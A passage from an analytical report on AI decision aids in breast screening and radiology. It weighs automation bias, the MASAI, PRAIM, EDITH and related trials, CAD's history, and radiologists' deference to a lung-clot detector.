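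The pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023) gave mammography readers AI suggestions, some of them wrong, with no explanation, a partial one or an extensive one. The readers' decisions followed the suggestions closely, and the amount of explanation made no significant difference. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of students and radiographers, heat maps tended to make people less sure of their diagnosis. Wrong AI feedback still lowered accuracy, by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among radiographers.

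On this evidence, explanations don't reliably increase people's trust in a model, as critics fear they do, or make people good at spotting its errors. The Milan result is the most encouraging and is worth repeating with different radiologists who get the heat maps in a different order. Pesapane also seems cautious about it, writing in the opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heat map can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

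### Reading first

The most common proposal, which Pesapane calls the cheapest protection available, is that radiologists should form an opinion before they see the model's recommendation. The Milan results give this almost no support. The wrong recommendation swayed radiologists in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before forming an opinion and 33.9% when they saw it afterwards.

If anything, the comparison makes reading first look better than it is, because the figure for AI-first cases probably includes some mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. The figure for cases they read first includes only those in which they abandoned a correct answer.

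Reading first may still help radiologists catch cancers the software fails to mark. A radiologist who has already searched the whole breast can't search it less because the software marked nothing, and the Milan experiment tested only wrong categories, so it didn't cover missing marks. Repeating the experiment by Taib and colleagues with the software's output hidden until the reader has answered would test this. Reading first also leaves a record of what the radiologist thought, so a hospital can later count how often radiologists changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the output. It takes longer, because the radiologist does a full reading and then considers the output.

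### Showing the model's uncertainty

According to RSNA, Thomas Dratsch suggested another remedy when the 2023 results came out, which was to show the probability of each output so that users can see how certain each suggestion is.

At the RSNA conference that ended on December 3, 2026, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues presented software that sorts an AI model's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases. For uncertain cases, it advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a mean sensitivity of 95% with the three zones, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% without AI.

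Those gains are striking, but AUC and specificity did not change significantly. Sensitivity rose by about 33 percentage points while AUC barely changed, so readers may have become quicker to call cancer without getting better at recognising it. A small study could easily miss the fall in specificity that this would cause. Cancers were also very common in the test. About a third of the mammograms that readers cleared without AI were cancers, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in ordinary screening. Bahl calls for larger reader studies.

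The approach is also difficult because a model's score is a poor measure of its certainty. Sarah Verboom, who led a Dutch study of 41,469 mammograms, explains in RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation* that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a separate estimate of certainty is needed. She told AuntMinnie, in *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI's uncertainty was high. Telling them to rely on their own judgement in those cases is reasonable, but that judgement is less reliable than usual.

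An uncertainty display also can't help when the model is confidently wrong. A cancer in the "reliable negative" zone might be harder for a radiologist to catch than one with no label.

### Training with feedback

Dratsch also suggested teaching users how the system produces its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions. General warnings don't seem to be enough. The 2023 pilot study encouraged different attitudes towards AI in four groups of readers before they began, but found no significant difference between the groups. Readers with more experience of AI or older detection software made about as many errors as those with less.

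Feedback on specific cases might work better, as it seemed to in the wider research on human–AI teams. Pesapane proposes that radiologists write one line each time they disagree with the model, so that after a year a department knows where its software fails. Sossavi and colleagues gave their second readers a page on the AI's common errors and a half-hour practice session on ten cases. Those readers corrected the AI more often than they corrected colleagues, but they all had the same training, so we can't tell whether it helped. No trial seems to have given some radiologists practice with feedback, withheld it from others, and then tested both groups with wrong advice.

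Such training would need cases like those 14 missed cancers, because experienced readers did worst on cancers the software left unmarked. Taib and colleagues would rather set the software's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers, and leave readers to dismiss the extra false alarms. But mammograms with more prompts took longer to read, with a median of 25 seconds for those with no prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

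In an editorial quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI software on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. Clauser points out that an update to the mammography machine or the AI can change how well the software performs, and that radiologists who are used to it working well may not notice.

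## Randomised trials of AI in breast screening

Unlike a reader study, a randomised trial uses real screening appointments. Researchers randomly assign each woman's mammogram to a reading process that uses AI or to the usual one, so the two groups should start with about the same number of cancers. The researchers can then count how many cancers each process finds and how many are diagnosed later.

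The largest completed trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which included 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden. It reported its final results in January 2026, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* described it then as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have done so.

### How MASAI worked

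*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure of one trial. After a radiographer took a mammogram, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned it to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The woman and the radiographer didn't know which, but the radiologists did. Women could opt out, and 127 of the first 80,160 did.

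In the AI group, the commercial program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could always see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also added marks on suspicious spots, which radiologists turned on only after looking at the plain image. It also flagged roughly the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists made every recall decision, and two of them discussed the difficult cases.

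Sixteen radiologists at one hospital in Malmö read the mammograms, and 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

Removing the second reader might have caused cancers to be missed, so the researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. The AI group required 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the control group's 83,231. The table shows the AI group's cancers by score.

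| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | 208 | 72.3 |
| No score (software failed) | 306 | two | 0 | 0 |

### More cancers found

The difference in detection fell just short of statistical significance at the safety check (p = 0.052) but was clearer in the full trial. The detection figures below come from *Augmentation or erosion?*. The interval cancer rates, sensitivity and specificity come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson's *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The raw counts and false positives come from the journal's press release, which ecancer reprinted as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

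| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44.2% less reading, with almost the same rate of false alarms. That is a very good result for a screening programme, and it comes from real patients rather than stored cases.

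What the extra cancers mean for the women is less clear. Counting interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although the two groups should have had about the same number. Some of the difference of 65 may be due to chance. The rest presumably reflects cancers that women in the control group also had but didn't yet know about. Radiologists will find some of those at the next screening, but others may never cause any trouble. Diagnosing a cancer that would never cause trouble is called overdiagnosis, and treating it does not help the woman.

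Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity, which here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening caught. If all 65 surplus cancers were harmless, leaving them out would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 76.9% (273 out of 355) and reduce the gain from nearly 7 percentage points to about 3.

At the safety check, radiologists had found 60 in situ cancers (such as DCIS) with AI and 38 without. Lång and colleagues consider this a possible concern, because low-grade in situ cancers may never progress. But radiologists also found more invasive cancers with AI (184, compared with 165 without), and according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, most of the extra cancers in the full trial were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The 2026 position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes this as a sign of real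 benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That conclusion seems a little premature, since a harmless invasive cancer would also be small and confined to the breast. The next screening round should help settle the question, because if AI mostly found cancers earlier, radiologists should then find fewer in the AI group.

MASAI measured when doctors found cancers, not how the women fared afterwards, although Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* described it as the first trial to show AI improving the outcomes of patients with breast cancer. In The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Lång said that researchers use interval cancers as a stand-in for deaths because deaths take many years to count.

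### The "12% reduction" in interval cancers

The press release said that AI-supported screening reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%, and many news outlets repeated the figure. It comes from comparing 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group with 93 in the other. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 41% of the time.

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The best estimate is therefore a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish that there was any reduction.

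MASAI was mainly a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new arrangement is no more than slightly worse than the old one. This makes sense when the new arrangement has some other advantage, in this case a large saving in radiologists' time. Lång and colleagues set the margin in advance at 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. To pass, the whole confidence interval had to be below that. Its upper end was 1.18, so the AI arrangement passed narrowly.

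The margin sets a limit on acceptable missed cancers, much as the 2% biopsy threshold does. Twenty per cent of the control group's rate is about 0.35 per 1,000, so the researchers were prepared to accept up to one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women in order to reduce the reading workload. They chose this figure deliberately and before they had the results, unlike the people who ended up with the 2% threshold.

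To establish a reduction, the whole confidence interval would have to be below 1. If AI prevents 12% of interval cancers, a trial with Swedish rates would need about 285,000 women in each group to have a 50% chance of showing it, and MASAI had about 53,000.

The press release also reported fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds in the AI group, with 75 invasive cancers against 89, 38 large ones against 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes against 59. Gommers and colleagues rightly present these comparisons as descriptive only. Even the largest difference, in aggressive subtypes, would arise by chance about one time in seven. All three differences favour the AI group, but they mostly count the same women, so they are not independent evidence.

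### What the software decided

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist decided whether to recall each woman, using the software as a decision aid. But the software itself decided how many radiologists read each woman's mammogram, and nobody had to approve its decision. At the time of the safety check, 36,815 of the 39,996 women in the AI group had been given one reader instead of two because of their score.

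Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. For 36,815 ordinary women, that would be about 16 cancers. The actual loss was presumably much smaller, because the software had selected women who were unlikely to have cancer. The extra cancers found more than offset this loss, but they were found in different women from those who lost a second reader.

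The score also affected how radiologists read. Lång and colleagues write that they designed the procedure to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on mammograms they knew were low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on those they knew were high-risk. They were trying to use the same tendency that researchers treat as a danger in the experiments with planted errors.

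This arrangement is sensible when the score accurately reflects the odds of cancer. A radiologist who knows that 0.2 in 1,000 similar women have cancer should want stronger evidence before recalling someone than if the figure were 72 in 1,000. The arrangement works badly for a woman whose cancer gets a low score. She has one reader instead of two, her mammogram has no software marks if the score is 7 or less, and the reader expects to find nothing. In earlier studies with the same version of the software, only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10, so more than half would have been in the single-reader group, though many of those would have been hard for anyone to see.

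Lång and colleagues conclude that the AI caused no harmful automation bias, since false positives did not increase. But false positives can only show too much trust in the software's alarms, and too much trust in its low scores would lead to missed cancers among low-scoring women. The overall interval cancer rate is reassuring on this point, though more missed cancers among low-scoring women could be offset by fewer among high-scoring women. A direct comparison would need scores for the control group, whose mammograms the software did not analyse during the trial. The researchers are keeping the images so that they can run newer software on them later.

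The software flagged 490 women as extra high risk. The radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 of those (72%) had cancer. If the software had recalled all 490, another 301 women would have come back for tests, and the recall rate among all women screened with the software would have risen from 2.2% to 2.9%. Some of those 301 may have had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, which only follow-up could reveal, but I think these figures are the best evidence in the trial for leaving the recall decision to a person.

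A software update can also change which women get a second reader, even if the hospital keeps the same rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared MASAI's version of Transpara with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to practically the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%).

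### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Radiologists in MASAI had to read about 5,000 low-scoring mammograms (scores of 1 to 7) to find one cancer. At the $10 per reading assumed earlier, their time cost about $50,000 per cancer found. A screening programme could decide that this is worth paying or let the software clear those mammograms by itself.

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, described at the start, tested the second option with the same company's software. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, 17,333 of the women had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis. The software cleared about two-thirds of the examinations, and radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that, compared with double reading, this strategy raised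 detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, roughly the same ratio as under double reading.

The extra cancers in AITIC must have come from the third of examinations that radiologists read with the software's help, because nobody read the rest. AITIC therefore tested the software as a decision-maker for most of the women and as a decision aid for the others, so the total could hide cancers missed in the first group. MASAI's results suggest that few would be missed, since radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. That figure may be too low, however, because a radiologist who knows a mammogram has a low score may search it less thoroughly.

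Clearing mammograms automatically would also remove a step where someone considers the woman's symptoms. In MASAI, radiologists could recall a woman who had reported a lump if her mammogram wasn't safely normal. Symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9. A programme without human readers for these women would need another way to identify those who report a lump.

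AITIC was a paired trial in which each woman's examination went through both the AI strategy and double reading. This design is efficient because it compares the two strategies on the same cancers. But it can't compare interval cancers as MASAI did, because doctors treat any cancer that either strategy catches, and nobody finds out whether it would have surfaced later under the other. Double reading also checked the examinations that the software cleared, so the trial can't show how a programme would perform without that protection.

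An earlier paired trial in Stockholm, ScreenTrustCAD, came closest to testing a model without radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that it included 55,000 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could then compare how different combinations of readers would have performed. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that AI with one radiologist, and AI alone, did about as well as two radiologists. Replacing one radiologist with AI also reduced false positives.

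"AI alone" means that the AI alone chose which mammograms the conference would discuss. The conference participants still decided whom to recall, and they recalled only 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged. ScreenTrustCAD is therefore decent evidence that software can clear mammograms about as well as radiologists can, but not that it can decide whom to recall without them.

Other studies use the software only to add to the usual care. In the British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram without AI. If they cleared one that the software flagged as suspicious, a panel of senior readers looked at it again. A wrong all-clear from the software does no harm because people have already read the mammogram, but the panel takes extra time. *AI-based selection of individuals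 for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which AI selected women for an additional MRI scan. The software again controls how much attention a woman receives, this time by increasing it.

### The UK trial of 700,000 women

The next large trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), tests AI in place of the second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports an earlier simulation of this, using Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services. The researchers estimated that replacing the second reader would cut reading time by 32% and find 17.7% more cancers. They then ran the system live at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care, and had to reset the threshold because the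 new data differed from the stored data. In a working programme, a wrongly set threshold would change how many women get a further look, and staff might not notice for some time.

ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, plans for 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random. Each clinic day is also assigned at random to one of three arms, so all the women who attend that day get the same arrangement:

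- In the control arm, two people read each mammogram.
- In the second-reader arm, one person reads it first and the AI then looks for cancers that person may have missed.
- In the triage arm, the AI goes first. One person reads the mammograms it rates low-risk and two read those it rates high-risk, with the AI's result available to them.

Disagreements about recall go to one or more human arbitrators, as does every mammogram in the triage arm with a very high score. The AI can't recall anyone, and at least one person looks at every mammogram. But in the second-reader arm, if that person sees nothing and the AI doesn't flag the mammogram, no second person checks it. For most women in that arm, the AI therefore replaces the second human reader.

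The trial's two main outcomes are whether AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, about the difference seen at MASAI's safety check, and whether it leads to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. The researchers will also record how readers behave, including how their performance changes with experience, time on task and the AI's threshold. The trial may help show whether people do better when they read before seeing the AI's opinion, because readers do so in one arm but not the other. However, the two arms also differ in how many people read each mammogram, and the researchers plan to compare each arm with the control arm, not with each other.

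The EDITH trial is behind schedule. The UK government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* announced it in February 2025, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that testing would start that April. The registry later gave May 2026 as the date of first enrolment. In November 2026, NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* said that recruitment had begun in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites, and would continue for three years. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* reports that the team has tested four AI systems for accuracy.

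The registry lists the end of 2028 as EDITH's expected finish, but three years of recruitment from November 2026 would last until late 2029. Results on detection and recall therefore seem unlikely before 2030. Results on interval cancers would take about three more years, the gap between screens in England. With about 220,000 women in each arm and a longer gap between screens than in MASAI, EDITH might just be large enough to establish a reduction in interval cancers of the size MASAI suggested. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* mentions further randomised trials under way in Norway and Australia.

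### From recall to biopsy

MASAI tested several changes at once. The software decided how many radiologists read each mammogram, showed them a score, marked suspicious spots and flagged women for near-automatic recall. Any of these could account for the extra cancers detected. If the marks were responsible, a hospital could keep two readers for everyone and perhaps detect even more. If the scores were responsible, the marks may be unnecessary. Researchers would have to vary these features independently to separate their effects, as Agarwal and colleagues did with AI predictions and clinical history in their chest X-ray experiment.

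MASAI also had no arm in which the software decided on recall by itself. Jessie Gommers, who led the final analysis, says in the press release that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. That is true, but only because the trial didn't test replacing them. Its only evidence against doing so is that radiologists chose not to recall 301 of the women the software flagged.

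None of these trials randomised the decision whether to do a biopsy. Lång and colleagues do not list biopsy rates among the outcomes for MASAI, EDITH's registry entry does not include them either, and the published accounts of AITIC and ScreenTrustCAD described here give recalls and cancers, not biopsies. Finding more cancers certainly means more biopsies that find cancer, but the Duke team and others hope to prevent benign biopsies.

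The MASAI results limit how much AI could have increased benign biopsies. At the safety check, 617 women in the AI group had been recalled without having cancer, compared with 614 in the control group. Benign biopsies after a recall come from these women, so AI can't have increased them much unless doctors did biopsies on a larger share of the women. That is possible. Lång and colleagues suspect that the software may be oversensitive to calcium specks, a common sign of in situ cancer. Another image can show that many cysts are harmless, but it can't always settle the question for specks. Hospital records should show how many of these women in each group had a needle biopsy, and counting them would be much cheaper than another trial.

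## Systems in daily use: what happened after adoption

American clinics were using software to help read mammograms more than twenty years before MASAI, and in some of them biopsies increased. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first program for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998. CAD is a decision aid by design. It marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether any need another look.

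### Marks on every mammogram

CAD spread quickly once insurers paid for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2015, it cost the US more than $400 million a year. The early evidence in its favour came mostly from laboratory tests, which measured how many known cancers the software marked on selected mammograms.

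In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of CAD in ordinary clinics. They analysed 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time, and the table shows their results.

| Per 1,000 screening mammograms | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 101 | 132 |
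| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| of these, invasive | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| of these, DCIS | 1.17 | 1.57 |

Biopsies rose by about 20%, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which may be due to chance. But only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. A 2% threshold accepts 49 benign biopsies to find one cancer, so by that standard the extra biopsies would be worthwhile. But the raw rates in the table give nearly 60 biopsies per additional cancer, and if CAD found no more cancers, the extra biopsies had no benefit. Any additional cancers were also probably DCIS, which does less harm on average when missed.

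Other researchers disputed the result. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a study led by Gromet, in which CAD made a single reader more sensitive with only a small rise in recalls. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* cites a 2011 follow-up that, like Fenton, found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity.

Lehman and colleagues, who had more data and newer equipment, compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The team did not count biopsies, but recalls were no higher with CAD (87 per 1,000) than without it (91 per 1,000). The extra false alarms of the early years had apparently disappeared, perhaps because radiologists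 had learned to ignore most of CAD's marks. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

The most worrying figures come from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues warn that this is a subgroup analysis, and radiologists may have used CAD more on difficult cases.

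### Why an aid could raise biopsies without finding more cancer

The first explanation is the number of marks. Lehman and colleagues write that, even on the most optimistic view, CAD would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and would place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms. A radiologist who correctly dismissed 98.5% of 2,000 false marks would still act on 30 of them, which is about the rise in recalls that Fenton's team saw.

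A mark that appears on most mammograms also carries very little information. Its likelihood ratio in the earlier formula is close to 1, so it should barely change a radiologist's estimate. A radiologist who gives it even slightly too much weight will recall many women who are just below the threshold.

CAD was also good at marking calcium specks, a common sign of DCIS. Both studies found more DCIS with CAD, though in Fenton's study the rise in the detection rate could be due to chance. If the software draws attention to specks, doctors will biopsy more of them and find more DCIS, some of it harmless.

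CAD marks can also draw radiologists' attention away from unmarked cancers. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal when CAD had not marked it. Later experiments found the same automation bias with modern software. With this bias, CAD would help radiologists find some cancers but cause them to miss others, and the total found would stay about the same.

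The radiologist made every decision throughout. Having a person decide did not prevent the extra biopsies, because the software changed what the radiologist worried about.

### PRAIM: an alert only when the radiologist sees nothing

Modern programs are more accurate, and designers can also make them interrupt less often. The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested this in daily practice. Nora Eisemann of the University of Lübeck led the study, and some of her team worked for Vara, which makes the model used in the study. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

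The model carried out the decision referral that Leibig and colleagues had simulated, including the alert when a radiologist judges a highly suspicious mammogram to be normal. The one important change was that radiologists still read the mammograms with very low scores, which the model only tagged "normal" in the worklist.

Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts among 260,739 women, or about nine per 1,000. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts and recalled 541 women as a result, 204 of whom had cancer. This was one cancer for every 11 alerts, compared with one for thousands of marks with CAD. The researchers say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. The second radiologist who independently reads every mammogram might have caught some of them anyway, but the alerts evidently helped find many cancers with little extra work.

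Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were correct. Some may have marked a cancer that the radiologist dismissed twice. The researchers planned to look for these cancers over two to three years of follow-up.

### The selection problem in PRAIM

PRAIM was a non-randomised study in which each radiologist chose, for each mammogram, whether to open it in the AI viewer or the usual software. The study counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI viewer.

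Feedback sessions showed that some radiologists went through the "normal" mammograms quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to the old software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together, and marks made in one program did not display properly in the other at the consensus conference. As a result, mammograms with little chance of cancer went into the AI group, and more suspicious ones stayed in the control group.

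In an invented example, two radiologists read 1,000 mammograms that are tagged "normal" and show no cancers, and 1,000 others that include 12 cancers. They use the AI viewer for 900 of the tagged mammograms and 500 of the others, including 6 with cancer, and it does not change what they find. The AI group then has 6 cancers in 1,400 women (4.3 per 1,000) and the control group has 6 in 600 (10 per 1,000), so the AI appears to have cut the detection rate by more than half.

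The researchers corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated the probability p that a mammogram would be in the AI group, based on who read it and whether it had the "normal" tag. Each mammogram in the AI group then counts as 1 − p, and each in the control group as p. In the example, p is 0.9 for "normal" mammograms and 0.5 for the others. The "normal" mammograms therefore count as 90 in each group and the others as 250, which gives both groups the same cancer rate, 8.8 per 1,000.

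In the real data, the correction changed more than the size of the effects.

| | AI, raw | Control, raw | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Biopsies that found cancer | 59.0% | 60.5% | 64.5% | 59.2% |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI than without it (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled no more women. In the raw figures, they recalled noticeably more women with AI. Presumably the radiologists who used the AI viewer most were also those who recall women most readily, and adjusting for who read each mammogram removes this effect. The "normal" tags can't explain the difference, because they put less suspicious mammograms into the AI group, which should have lowered its recall rate.

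The adjusted figures also suggest that finding more cancers did not mean more benign biopsies, a question the published trial results leave open. Multiplying the biopsy rate by the share of biopsies that found no cancer gives about 3.7 benign biopsies per 1,000 women with AI and 3.9 without. The raw figures give 4.5 and 3.9, so this result, unlike the gain in detection, depends on the adjustment being right.

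In one of several tests of the method, the researchers analysed a pretend intervention with no real effect, and the method correctly found almost no effect (0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to +11.6%). But the correction distinguishes only "normal" mammograms from the rest. Among the rest, the model rated 3.7% in the AI group highly suspicious, compared with 3.3% in the control group. If that gap remained after the weighting, the AI group had slightly more cancers to find.

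Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) accounts for much of the gain in detection. Radiologists found 1.4 cases per 1,000 with AI and 0.8 without it, while invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be chance. Computer-aided detection (CAD) had also shifted detection toward DCIS, but PRAIM found no sign of the fall in invasive cancers that had offset the increase with CAD.

### What the "normal" tag did to readers

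Unlike the software in MASAI, PRAIM's model also scored the control group's mammograms, which gives some evidence on whether a low score makes radiologists overlook cancers.

| Mammograms tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Doctors found 20 cancers among these women in the AI group, compared with about 36 expected at the control group's rate. The gap is on the border of what chance would produce, and the same selection problem affects it. Radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women, so simple inattention doesn't seem to explain the gap. It appeared after recall, when doctors biopsied 4.3% of the women in the AI group and 7.4% in the control group. The tag may have reassured the doctors at the recall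 appointment, if they knew about it, or radiologists using AI may have recalled women with milder findings. Even if the tag caused doctors to miss 16 cancers, the alerts led them to find 204.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared all the "normal" mammograms by itself, making it the decision-maker for 56.7% of women. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. However, the software would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the "normal" tag.

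Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a "normal" mammogram in the AI viewer. At that rate, one reader needs about 84 hours to find one of those 20 cancers, and German screening uses two readers. For each cancer, there were 94 recalls of women without cancer, but only three benign biopsies. If biopsies were the only harm, reading these mammograms would be well worth it at 49 to 1. The case for letting software clear them depends on how much radiologists' time and needless recalls matter.

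### Five years with a lung-clot detector

PRAIM took place while radiologists were still getting used to the software, and the researchers expect the radiologists' behaviour to change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists for much longer, in a US hospital system that introduced a model for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The data cover 117,063 CT scans signed by 389 radiologists, about half of them from before the model was introduced.

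When the model flags a scan, the radiologist gets an orange alert and a heat map over the suspicious spot, and can accept or ignore the flag. Radiologists agreed with 97% of the model's negative results and 84% of its flags. They rejected about 30% of the flags in the first year of use and about 12% by the second year, after which the rate stayed roughly level.

This may be because radiologists learned that flags they used to dismiss were often right. They may also have deferred more to the software, checking the flags less carefully as they got used to them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit both explanations, and add that fear of liability could lead doctors to agree with the software whether or not it is right.

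Radiologists can't have learned much from patient feedback. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, so a radiologist who rejected a flag rarely found out what had been there. They could still have learned by looking at the heat maps, but the typical radiologist moved the cursor over the key image, which the researchers use as a sign of attention, for only about a third of the flags.

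Neither explanation accounts for the nearly unchanged share of scans with a diagnosis, which was 10.1% before the model and 10.3% with it. The model flagged 10.7% of scans, so if radiologists went from rejecting 30% of the flags to rejecting 12%, they should have diagnosed about two more clots per 100 scans, whether or not those clots were real. The monthly figures show no visible rise, but they vary from 7% to 14%, so they could hide one. Otherwise, radiologists may have become stricter with other scans, or the flags may have changed as new sites and patients joined.

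Some radiologists still often rejected the model's flags. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero, but the rate for the most sceptical 5% fell from 65% to 30% and then rose to about 50% by the fifth year. Some of this spread is probably noise, because the median radiologist read about five of these scans a month and saw around seven flags a year. At that volume, rejecting half may mean rejecting three or four flags.

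### What the follow-up scans suggest

When patients returned within 30 days, their second scans gave some indication of whether the radiologist or the model had been right. Only 26 patients whose flag the radiologist had rejected had a second scan. The radiologist and the model both classified that scan as clear for 17 of them (65%) and as showing a clot for eight (31%).

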